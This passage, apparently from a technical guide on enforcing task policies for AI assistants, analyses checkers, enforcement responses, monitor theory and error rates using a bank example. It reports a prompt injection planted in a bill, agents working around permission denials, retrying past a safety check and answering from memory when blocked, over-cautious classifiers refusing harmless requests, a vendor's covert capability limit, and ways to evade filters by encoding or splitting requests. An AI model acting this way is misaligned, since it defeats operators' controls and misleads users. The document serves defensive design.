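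The judge works only from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so it can't use information the operator leaves out. In the finance example, the operator has to put the date of the earnings release in the agent's instructions. The bank should therefore check account ownership in code, along with its $500 limit, although Google's documentation uses refund limits as examples of rules for the judge.

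In documenting these checks, neither company reports how often they miss violations or block legitimate calls. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial before enforcement. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains how to run such a trial, which works like the one Databricks suggests. Each check also adds computation, and a sample log entry for a single refund shows 1,859 tokens.

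### When a permitted question gets a forbidden answer

A customer who asks how index funds work has made a permitted request, but the model may still add a recommendation. The bank's rule forbids suggesting what this particular customer should do, and a checker can apply it directly to the answer:

| Part of the answer | Bank's rule |
|---|---|
| "An index fund holds the investments in a published index." | Permitted |
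| "At 52, you should move half of your savings into one." | Forbidden |
| "I can't say whether you should move your savings into one." | Permitted |

An answer check could also reduce false refusals. The bank might be unsure whether "Should I expect a penalty if I take money out early?" is a request for advice. If the bank lets the model answer, the checker can test whether the draft explains the penalty or tells the customer what to do. The bank then doesn't have to guess what the customer wanted, though it may have to discard the answer.

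In Kholkar and Ahuja's tests, GPT-4o scored slightly lower on outputs than on inputs, so the limited evidence doesn't suggest that answers are easier to judge than requests.

Checks based on the user's goals are poorly suited to catching forbidden advice, because a customer who asks about index funds may welcome a recommendation, and giving one could count as serving the customer's goal. Task Shield has this weakness, although it reads the assistant's text as well as its tool calls and would flag an offer to post a summary on social media if the user had only asked for the summary. Microsoft says Task Adherence can flag answers that are inconsistent with the customer's input, but this check has the same weakness. Google's semantic governance policies check tool calls. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, a separate product called Model Armor inspects agents' answers, but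 for leaked data and prompt injection. To catch advice, the bank would need its own rule for answers, such as Databricks' rule against individualised advice.

The bank also has to hold back the answer until the check finishes. Many assistants display text as the model writes it, so a customer could read the advice before the checker rejects it. Google's policy engine doesn't support streamed responses, even for checking tool calls. Checking one sentence at a time would shorten the wait, but it would miss advice that is spread over several sentences. For example, the assistant might write, "Index funds suit people who won't need the money for ten years. You told me you won't need yours until you're 65." Together, these sentences advise a 52-year-old customer to buy index funds, though neither does so alone.

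Code can do part of the checking when the forbidden content is a known value. If the assistant has read a balance that the customer isn't allowed to see, code can search the answer for that number. It would find "$11,240" but miss "a little over eleven thousand".

### When the customer changes the task

A customer's new instruction can extend what the assistant may do, up to the limits of the bank's policy. If the customer asks the assistant to pay the boiler bill and later writes "pay the electricity bill too", the second payment becomes part of the task. If those words appear in the boiler bill instead, they shouldn't change what the assistant may do.

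Task Shield adds the instructions in each new user message to its list of goals, but its published procedure never removes any. If the customer writes, "Actually, don't pay the plumber," the original goal stays on the list, and the payment could still score 1 against it. The model may account for the cancellation because its input also includes the conversation, but the scoring rule doesn't ensure this.

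*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to cancel only the permissions that a change affects. Cancelling every approval after each change would be safer, but the user would have to approve the same things repeatedly. The software keeps a graph of what the user has authorised, facts from trusted sources, and values calculated from either. Each link shows that one item depends on another.

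For example, a customer might ask the bank to send $40 to the landlord and €150 to a relative in Spain, spending no more than $200 on the second payment. Both payees are on file, and the bank's exchange service quotes $175 for the euros. The payment to Spain is authorised under this condition:

*authorised = the quote is current AND the customer's limit is still in force AND quote ≤ limit*

The customer then raises the amount to €190. This invalidates the old quote, so the software gets a new one for $222. That exceeds the $200 limit, so the payment is no longer authorised. The software asks the customer only whether to raise that limit, and the landlord's $40 remains approved. If the customer had asked for €450, the cost would have been $525. The software would then block the payment, because a customer can't override the bank's own $500 limit.

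When several details are missing, the software asks only for those that don't follow from another answer. If the customer hasn't said which account to use, it asks once, not for every payment from that account. Some consequences need separate approval. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a traveller uses a $500 non-refundable certificate to buy a $348 ticket. Approving the purchase doesn't count as approving the loss of the remaining $152. Just before acting, the software checks that the approval and the facts behind it are still current.

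Wang and colleagues tested the method on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, 50 for an airline and 114 for a retailer, with a language model playing the customer. The table combines the results for three assistant models, for a total of 492 runs per method. AgentSpec and ToolGuard check individual calls against rules, and Progent generates permissions for the task. Unsafe changes are those that broke the policy or lacked authorisation.

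| Method | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 366 | 75 |
| AgentSpec | 361 | 41 |
| ToolGuard | 312 | 43 |
| Progent | 291 | 45 |
| Authorization closure graph | 379 | 8 |

Two AI reviewers judged whether the changes were safe, and a person settled their disagreements. The safer method didn't complete fewer tasks overall.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from keeping unaffected approvals. On the airline tasks, the full method had 6 runs with an unsafe change, compared with 18 for a version that cancelled every approval after a change and asked for everything missing. This is surprising, since asking again should be more cautious. In a separate test with fixed rules and no language model, cancelling every approval caused no unsafe changes, but that version ran out of questions more often. When the customer would answer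 up to four questions, it safely completed 37.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the full method. The extra unsafe changes on the airline tasks may reflect how models behave in longer conversations, or chance.

The graph also relies on developers to specify correctly what each action depends on, and on software to interpret the customer's new instruction. If the customer writes "make it 40 more for the landlord", the software could raise the first payment from $40 to $80 or send a second payment of $40. Either way the landlord gets $80, unless the first $40 has already been sent. In that case, changing the payment to $80 could bring the total to $120.

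## What happens to a request that breaks the policy

When a checker finds that a request breaks the policy, the operator's software has to handle the request. The table lists six possible responses to a bank customer who writes, "I'm 52 and have $80,000 in savings. Should I move it into index funds?"

| Response | What the bank's software does |
|---|---|
| Block | Sends a fixed message that the assistant can't give investment advice |
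| Rewrite | Changes the question to "How do index funds differ from savings accounts?" |
| Ask | Offers the customer a general explanation or a call with an adviser |
| Narrow the permissions | Continues the conversation but stops the assistant from opening accounts or preparing transfers |
| Reroute | Passes the question to a model that can only quote approved product descriptions |
| Log | Lets the assistant answer and records the violation |

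### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied the limits of such responses long before assistants existed. Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's actions and can only stop the program. Schneider described them as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and a table of the actions allowed in each one, with the state that each action leads to:

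*next state = δ(current state, action)*

If the table has no entry for an action, the monitor halts the program. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that a program breaks at a specific moment and can't repair afterwards. "No payments from a locked account" is a safety property, but "every payment must have an entry in the compliance record by the end of the session" isn't, because the program can still make the entry after the payment.

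In *Edit Automata*, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005) described a monitor, called an *edit automaton*, that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action that the program never requested. Its output must always obey the rule, and a run that already obeyed the rule must keep its effect. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that eventually end, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that software can check on a finished run, provided that doing nothing obeys the rule. It does this by holding actions back until the whole sequence obeys the rule, then releasing them.

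Suppose the bank has the rule about compliance entries and also forbids the assistant to write to an unknown address after reading account data. A planted instruction in the boiler bill leads the assistant to propose three actions, after which the session ends:

| Proposed action | Security automaton | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's balance | Allows it and moves to the state "data read" | Allows it and moves to the state "data read" |
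| Email the balance to an unknown address | Halts the run | Suppresses the email |
| Pay the plumber $180 | Never reaches this action | Holds the payment, inserts a compliance entry, then releases the payment |

Both monitors prevent the leak, but only the edit automaton gets the plumber paid. The security automaton couldn't enforce the rule about compliance entries even without the email. If it allowed the payment, the session might end before the assistant made the entry. If it halted the run before the payment, it would also stop sessions in which the entry was about to follow.

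Delaying an action works only if the assistant can continue without the result. The bank can delay a payment for a few seconds, but an assistant that needs an account balance can't do much until it has the number.

Both theories also assume that the monitor recognises every action correctly. This is nearly true of a payment call, which has a fixed name and fixed fields, but not of a customer's question, because a checker has to infer the task from the wording. A mistake can also affect later decisions. If the balance appears in an attachment that the checker labels "general document", the automaton never moves to the state "data read", so it will allow the email. The proofs then guarantee only that the sequence of labels obeys the rule.

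### Blocking

Blocking suits actions that can't be undone and requests that no rewording could make acceptable, such as a request for the brother's balance. It is also the easiest response to audit, because after the decision the system only sends the customer a message.

The wording of a refusal can reveal private information. "You can't see your brother's account" confirms that the brother has one, so the assistant could instead say "I can only show accounts that you hold." For the index-fund question, the bank can safely tell the customer that the assistant doesn't give advice, so that the customer can go to an adviser. A vague message like "I can't help with that" may lead the customer to reword a question that the bank will never answer.

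After a denial, an agent may try other ways to finish the task. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such denials on 12 coding agents, each given 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Each agent ran every task three times in each of three settings. In the open setting, the agents had administrator rights and full internet access. The middle setting removed the administrator rights. The strictest setting also limited the agents to an approved list of websites and a few writable folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out only when an action failed.

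Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. The table shows how runs of the other 82 ended.

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. Most of the extra failures under the strictest policy were runs that timed out, and most of the rest produced wrong solutions. Across all 89 tasks, each agent's average cost rose by 16% to 167%. In a closer study of one agent on two tasks, the median cost roughly tripled on both, although the success rate on one stayed at 84%. Davidovich and colleagues attribute almost all of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code after the policy blocked the usual download.

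Most of the losses came from 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution stopped working and the researchers had to write another. Success on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. An operator can use this to find such problems before launch. For example, the bank could run its standard procedures for paying a bill or changing an address under the new policy, without any model, and see which ones fail.

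Davidovich and colleagues also compared runs within the strictest setting. On the 32 affected tasks, agents solved 66.2% of runs with no blocked action and 46.7% of runs with at least one. The researchers call these figures associations because harder tasks may lead to both more blocked actions and more failures, and an agent that anticipates the policy may avoid the forbidden action. The fall from 70.3% to 54.5% is better evidence of the policy's effect because the same agents attempted the same tasks and only the restrictions changed.

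The agents seem to have retried less often when a denial looked final. Runs that hit the website restriction had an average of 10.5 network denials, and one run had 171, though some of these came from installation software that retries automatically. The agents never retried after errors that presented a denial as final, such as the error for trying to write to a read-only folder. The bank's denial message to an assistant should therefore make clear that retrying won't work and name a permitted alternative if there is one.

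A repeated request sometimes gets through because the checker's decision varies. In the same study, OpenAI's own safety check flagged 43 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol as possible cybersecurity risks. The coding program reconnected and repeated the request, and 25 of those runs then finished. The bank could store each denial and reuse it when the same request returns, although this wouldn't catch a reworded request.

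Agents that are denied access to data may also answer without it. One of the impossible tasks was to count the tokens in an online dataset that the policy blocked. In 13 runs, agents submitted the exact number anyway and passed, possibly because they had memorised it in training. A bank's assistant that can't access an account might invent the balance, since it won't have memorised it. Code should therefore check that any account figure in an answer came from a successful lookup.

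### Rewriting

Rewriting can save the permitted part of a request. Cisco's task control patent application claims it as an alternative to blocking but doesn't specify how the new prompt should differ from the old one. The software could do it in at least three ways:

| Method | Customer's wording | Prompt sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the forbidden part | "How do index funds work, and should I move my savings into them?" | "How do index funds work?" |
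| Generalise the question | "I'm 52 and have $80,000 in savings. Should I move it into index funds?" | "How do index funds differ from savings accounts?" |
| Add a constraint | "Should I move my savings into index funds?" | The same question, followed by "Explain the general considerations, but don't recommend what this customer should do." |

Removing the forbidden part works well when a message contains two separable requests. The model never receives the forbidden request, so it can't answer it by mistake. But leaving it out without explanation may look like an oversight to the customer, so the assistant should say that it answered only the allowed one.

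Generalising is riskier because the customer may not know that the question has changed. Suppose a customer asks, "Should I move my savings?" and the model receives only the generalised question. It answers, "Over long periods, index funds have usually grown faster than savings accounts." This explains the general point, but the customer will probably read it as a yes, which is what the advice rule was meant to prevent. A checker that compares the answer only with the rewritten question may miss the problem, so it should also use the customer's original wording.

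Adding a constraint keeps the customer's wording, including details the model may need. The bank then depends on the model to follow the constraint, which is as likely to fail as an instruction in the system prompt. Customers can also argue against the constraint in their next message.

False alarms make every kind of rewriting more harmful. If the checker mistakes "Should I expect a penalty if I take money out early?" for a request for advice, the software might change it to "How do retirement accounts work?" The customer then gets a long answer without the fact they needed. Even if that answer breaks no rule, it fails Ligatti and colleagues' conditions, which require a permitted request to keep its effect.

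Rewriting an action can do more damage than rewriting a question. If a customer asks the bank to send $600 to the landlord, lowering the amount to $499 would meet the bank's limit but leave part of the rent unpaid. Software should never change a payee, amount or date without asking the customer.

A simple test separates the changes that software can make alone from those that need the customer's agreement:

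*tasks in the new prompt ⊆ tasks in the original ∩ permitted tasks*

The symbol ∩ means that only tasks in both sets count. Suppose a customer asks how index funds work and then asks, "should I move my savings into them?" Cutting the second question passes the test, because the customer also asked for the explanation. If the customer asked only for advice, turning that into a request for an explanation fails the test, because the customer never asked for one. The bank can still offer an explanation, but the customer should choose whether to accept it.

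The software has to check the rewritten prompt like any other. The rewriter might leave in "given that I'm 52", which could bring a personal recommendation back into the answer, or it might add a task by mistake. If the rewritten prompt fails the check, the software can try one more rewrite and block the request if that fails too, since repeated attempts add delay and give the checker more chances to miss a violation.

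Neither of Cisco's applications reports how often rewriting removes the violation or keeps the customer's meaning. The bank would need to test rewriting on its own rules anyway. It could rewrite a few hundred past requests, including some that the checker had wrongly flagged, and have two people judge each result. One would decide whether the new prompt obeyed the policy, and the other whether the customer would accept it as the same question. Both judgments are needed because a rewriter could do well on one by doing badly on the other. For example, replacing every prompt with "What services does the bank offer?" would satisfy the policy but lose the customer's question.

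### Asking a person

The bank can avoid most problems with hidden rewriting by offering the change openly: "I can't recommend an investment. Would you like me to explain how index funds differ from savings accounts, or arrange a call with an adviser?" This blocks the forbidden task and lets the customer choose the replacement. For the index-fund question, it is probably the best response.

Asking also works well when a rule protects the person being asked. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts* describes a change Microsoft made to Windows after users objected to vague statements about what AI agents could read. By default, an agent can't open files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. Windows first asks the user, who owns the files, for consent. The user can also set permissions separately for each agent.

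A customer can't waive a rule that protects somebody else, so a question about sharing the brother's balance should go to the brother, or to an employee who can check his consent. A customer also can't release the bank from its regulator's rules by saying they accept the risk of investment advice.

Approval requests are also of little use if people accept them out of habit, as Trident's users might. A useful request describes what the action will do, as in "Pay $180 to Ames Plumbing from your current account?" If the request is only to "allow payment access", the customer has to guess what they are approving.

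### Narrowing the permissions

The operator can restrict what the assistant does for the rest of the task instead of judging a single request. Microsoft announced controls of this kind in October 2026. The company's post, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), presents them as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt their protection continuously. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) summarises the approach as granting access for each task and tightening it as the agent's risk rises.

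EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three connected parts. Dynamic Permissions would limit an agent's authority to its assignment and the time needed to complete it. The agent could never have more authority than company rules allow or than the employee who sponsors it has:

*agent's permissions ⊆ company rules ∩ employee's permissions*

Dynamic Agent Risk would continually assess the agent's activity, along with signals from accounts, data, devices and networks. Dynamic Conditional Access would then use this assessment to restrict the agent. It could let the agent read data but not change it, require a person to approve an important action, or, at the highest risk levels, isolate or stop the agent.

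Removing only some of the assistant's permissions suits a task that began legitimately and then went wrong. When the bank's assistant opens the boiler bill and finds an instruction to send statements to a stranger, the software could remove the assistant's permission to pay or send messages. The customer could still ask what the bill was for, which would not be possible if the software halted the whole session.

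A restriction can also interrupt a task partway through. Suppose the assistant moves $180 out of savings to cover the bill, then loses its permission to pay. The bill remains unpaid and the money is in the wrong account. The bank can prevent this by treating the two steps as a unit and having the software complete or reverse them before it removes the permission. The bank also needs a rule for when to restore the permission, or one false alarm could stop the assistant from making payments for the rest of a long task.

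Leaving read access in place can be risky, because reading a record was often the violation itself in Zhao and Lin's tests. A bank that suspects an assistant of opening the wrong accounts should remove the assistant's access to accounts first.

Narrowing has very little effect on the index-fund question, because the model can recommend a fund without any tools. Removing access to the customer's savings data would make the advice less personal, but this customer has already typed their age and balance into the chat. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that controls should eventually assess whether an action fits the intent of the task. Software would still have to recognise the task to do this. Neither Lagonsin nor EconoTimes gives figures for how often the risk assessment restricts an agent that has done nothing wrong.

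### Sending the request to a more limited model

Anthropic used rerouting when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic says flagged requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can also be set to refuse these requests.

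Anthropic argues that an answer from a weaker model is much better for the user than a refusal. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill. According to Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, Fable 5 with its safeguards performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A student who triggers a false alarm still gets a competent explanation, and an attacker loses access to the stronger model's hacking ability.

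The company tuned the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags and counts whole sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The rate also varies widely between kinds of work. Davidovich and colleagues kept the safeguards on when they tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, which includes security tasks, and 27.6% of its runs contained at least one answer from Opus 4.8.

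Some false alarms were easy to find. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model soon after the launch, though the same question later received a normal answer.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary under the new rules. Many of these were correct under the old rules, which covered harmless requests too because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model sooner.

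*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of changing models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does.

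Anthropic told users about these fallbacks but initially hid another safeguard. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the company planned to "limit effectiveness" without telling users when requests targeted the development of advanced language models. It dropped the covert part of the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

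There are practical as well as moral objections to hidden limits. A researcher who gets a poor answer without a notice may blame the idea being tested rather than the weakened assistant. Hiding the limit makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers the classifier, but it harms every honest user whose request is flagged by mistake. The same argument applies to hidden rewriting at the bank.

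Passing the index-fund question to a less capable model would be a mistake. The bank forbids recommendations regardless of their quality, and a weaker model would probably give worse ones. The bank needs a model with a narrower job, such as one that selects from approved product descriptions and can't write its own text. It could still select a description that looks like a recommendation in context, but the compliance team would at least have approved every sentence.

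### Letting the request pass and logging it

Logging without blocking is most useful before a rule takes effect, in a trial like the ones Databricks and Google recommend. Staff can then review some of the requests the checker would have stopped and a random sample of those it would have allowed.

A trial lets real violations through, so it suits a ban on poems better than a ban on investment advice. The bank could test a new advice rule on past conversations, or keep enforcing the old rule and only log what the new one would have decided. Either test will probably underestimate how many violations the new rule misses, because some customers will start rewording their questions once the bank begins to refuse them.

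To make the log useful, the bank needs more than a list of refusals:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The request and answer, or a protected link to them | Staff need the wording to judge the decision |
| The task type and its probability | An error in recognition needs a different repair from an error in the rule |
| The user's role and the other facts the checker used | Staff can reconstruct the decision even if the bank's records later change |
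| The rule and the policy version | The bank may have edited the rule since |
| The checker's decision and what the enforcement point did | The system may have flagged a request without stopping it |
| What the user did next | A reworded request or a call to the branch may point to a false refusal |

Lagonsin reports that Microsoft's system also records agents' actions so that security teams can later work out why a risk arose and what to change. The last row of the table helps with this, because teams can't tell from the decision alone whether it solved the customer's problem.

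### Finding patterns in the log

Some violations appear only when staff compare several requests. A customer could ask for the historical returns of three funds in three separate sessions, then ask which of "the three we discussed" suits a 52-year-old. Anthropic says it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It also uses the stored traffic to find false positives.

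Counts of blocked actions can be misleading. Under the strictest policy in Davidovich and colleagues' study, the runs with complete records contained 5,800 blocked actions. These came from 675 runs of 74 tasks, and five tasks accounted for more than half of them. About 62% of the blocked network requests were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Alerting a security team to each blocked action would produce 5,800 alerts, most of them repeats. One alert per run would reduce the number to 675, and one summary per task would reduce it to 74.

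The bank could group refusals by conversation and rule in the same way, while keeping the individual events. As in Policy Studio, staff should read a few examples from each group in case it contains a mislabelled violation. The bank should send an immediate alert for a few serious patterns, such as repeated attempts to pay a new account after the customer reports a stolen phone. Requests for investment advice can wait for a weekly review. Alerts that staff have learned to ignore give no more protection than log entries, and they can delay the response to a serious alert.

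### Privacy in the log

A log of refused requests can hold more sensitive information than the systems the policy protects. Customers mention illness, divorce and debts when they explain why they need money. When employees use an assistant, the log may also show that someone asked about sick leave, a complaint against a manager or how to resign. If managers can browse these entries, the bank will have given them a new way to monitor staff, who may stop asking legitimate questions.

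Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 includes several limits that a bank could copy. The company says it won't use the stored traffic to train new models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. It logs each time a person opens the data, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

The bank could also keep the full text only for refusals and a small random sample of permitted requests, and store just the task type and decision for the others. It could replace each user's name with a code and have a separate team hold the key. Reviewers don't need to know who asked about index funds to decide whether the checker handled the question correctly. They would need the name if they saw signs in the log that an employee was opening neighbours' accounts, and a second person could approve that lookup.

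Keeping less data makes attacks and violations harder to find. A 30-day limit would hide an attack that unfolds over two months, and a small sample could miss a rare violation. The bank's regulator may also require it to keep some customer communications for longer. The bank can store those in a separate archive so that not everyone who tunes the checker can read them.

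## How often the checks fail, and why some failures cannot be removed

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 requests, and 1% of them break the policy. The checker catches 95% of the violations and wrongly stops 2% of the other requests:

| | Total | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Permitted requests | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |

The checker stops 293 requests, but only 95 of them, about a third, are violations. The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If *v* is the share of requests that break the policy, *r* the share of violations the checker catches, and *f* the false refusal rate:

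*share of alarms that are right = v × r / (v × r + (1 − v) × f)*

With the same checker, 98% of alarms would be right if half of all requests broke the policy, but under 5% would be right if one in 1,000 did. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic, so alarms look more reliable in tests than they are in use. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that 99.7% of a checker's alarms were right on a test with 369 violations and 238 harmless prompts. If violations made up 1% of traffic, only about 70% of alarms would be right at the same error rates. Even this figure is uncertain, because the test produced only one false alarm. The actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, in which case only about 30% of alarms would be right.

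High overall accuracy can hide a high rate of false alarms. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 91.8% accuracy across nearly 80,000 cases, but on content safety the checker flagged 54.3% of the safe examples. It still scored 85.2% on that part of the test because about three-quarters of the examples were unsafe. At a bank where 99% of requests are permitted, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 46%.

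### How errors add up

A customer who makes 20 permitted requests in a session has a good chance of at least one false refusal, even at a rate of 2%:

*1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33*

This assumes the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, so a customer asking about early withdrawals might be refused three times in a row while most other customers are never refused.

Errors also add up across the steps of a single check. If the software classifies the task and the context correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 90% of the time, though not every mistake changes the decision.

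Adding a second checker reduces missed violations but usually increases false refusals. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,215 access requests, with correct answers supplied by a policy engine. On its own, the model Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of 767 permitted ones. Also requiring approval from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard eliminated the one wrong approval but blocked 171 of those 757 permitted requests.

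### Why test scores overstate accuracy in use

Developers often test checkers on invented requests because real ones are private. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that stops programmers from sending confidential data to coding assistants. Its 2,000 test prompts were synthetic for this reason. The paper notes that real traffic may differ and that results ranged from 64.1% to 96.5% depending on the model behind the checker.

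A safety checker's accuracy on a public test, even a large one, may not predict its accuracy on new requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten checkers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while one of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some checkers were trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder. All but ten of the new prompts called for a refusal, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about false refusals.

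Scores in one field don't carry over to another either. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 checkers in eight domains and found that they had different strengths. The F1 score of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail ranged from 28 to 80 across the areas tested. A bank should therefore give little weight to a vendor's score on social media posts.

**Added documents.** Many tests give the checker only the request, but a working assistant may add retrieved documents to it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests. Across five checkers, this changed the verdict on the request in an average of 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Verdicts on answers changed in 8.4% of cases. A single passage caused most of the effect, and neither more reasoning nor a warning about the added context helped much.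 The bank could check the customer's message separately from the documents, but that check would miss a task stated only in an attachment.

**Languages.** *SingGuard* (2026) compares checkers on two multilingual collections, one of parallel prompts in many languages and one of toxic prompts from real use. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 score was 0.84 on the parallel prompts and 0.52 on the real ones. Several checkers flagged too few unsafe prompts in languages other than English. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which covers 61 model configurations in ten languages, finds that some models failed more often in English, perhaps because the test prompts were originally written in English. The bank needs a separate test for each language its customers use.

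**Long conversations and changing rules.** *SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well models followed a user's standing instructions over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% in most set-ups, including the simplest, where the user gave a single instruction at the start. It often fell more sharply after the user replaced the instructions. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that such drift levels off and that reminders reduce it. Both findings can be true, since a model may settle at a lower level of accuracy. Single-message tests would not detect the drop.

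**Disagreement about the right answer.** Accuracy is measured against labels that people don't always agree on. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people applied the same written safety policy to the same answers. They were unanimous on 87.7% of cases on average, but on only 64% of the hardest set. Jing and colleagues' three security experts agreed more often, on 186 of 200 cases. Some questions are ambiguous. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of someone asking what it costs to pay off a referee at a girls' soccer match. The labels for that question split almost evenly.

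Labelling with models doesn't remove the disagreement. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person and an automated judge agreed on 72 of 105 responses. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models agreed with human labels on 24 of 30 agent runs, but it found only one of the five violations that people had found.

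Labelling mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 requests are real violations, and its reviewers mislabel 1% of the violations and 1% of the permitted requests. They would overlook one violation and mark 99 permitted requests as violations, for a total of 198 requests labelled as violations. A perfect checker would allow the 99 permitted ones, so it would appear to miss half of all violations.

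Most of these measurements concern harmful content, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for task rules. They also mostly leave out how people respond to being refused. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can disguise the request, as in OffTopicEval, or split the task into parts that look innocent. Fixed test cases don't adapt this way, so they probably underestimate how many violations a determined user can get through.

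### Limits on judging meaning

Some of these failures can be reduced with better data, but a few theoretical results suggest that no checker can remove them all. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a checker can't reliably judge the meaning of a model's answers. Their main argument rests on four premises:

1. The model can follow any instruction for converting its answer into another form, such as a code.
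2. The user knows how to reverse the conversion.
3. A forbidden answer is still forbidden after the conversion, because the user can recover it.
4. The checker sees only the converted answer and doesn't know which conversions the user can reverse.

Any innocent-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in another form, so a checker that had to stop every possible violation would have to block every answer.

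The argument is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they convert text, and that the strict result doesn't cover a checker that reads the request together with the answer. They also don't consider checks on a model's hidden states.

Rice's theorem (1953) is relevant to checking requests that contain programs. It states that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. A checker therefore can't recognise every program that does something forbidden. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too.

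### Permitted parts that make a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about checks that judge each conversation on its own:

1. A forbidden result can be divided into parts that are each permitted.
2. The user can ask for the parts in separate conversations.
3. The user knows how to put them together.

Every check can then give the right answer for its own conversation while the user still gets the forbidden result. Glukhov and colleagues say the third premise limits the argument, because a person who knows exactly how the parts fit together may already know most of the result.

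The argument also matters less for some task rules than for rules about dangerous information. If a bank customer reads explanations of five funds in five conversations and then picks one, the assistant hasn't recommended anything and the customer has broken no rule. But many small payments can make a large total, and a limit on that total works only if code adds up the payments from all of the customer's conversations.

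### Filters weaker than the model

Operators usually want a checker that is much cheaper to run than the assistant. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on such checkers. They assume that:

1. The filter judges the prompt without access to the model's internal workings.
2. The filter runs much faster than the model. If it were equally powerful, the operator could use it in place of the model.
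3. The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, which vary widely.
4. *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a fixed, large amount of computation to solve.

A standard puzzle of this kind asks for the value of:

*r^(2^t) mod n*

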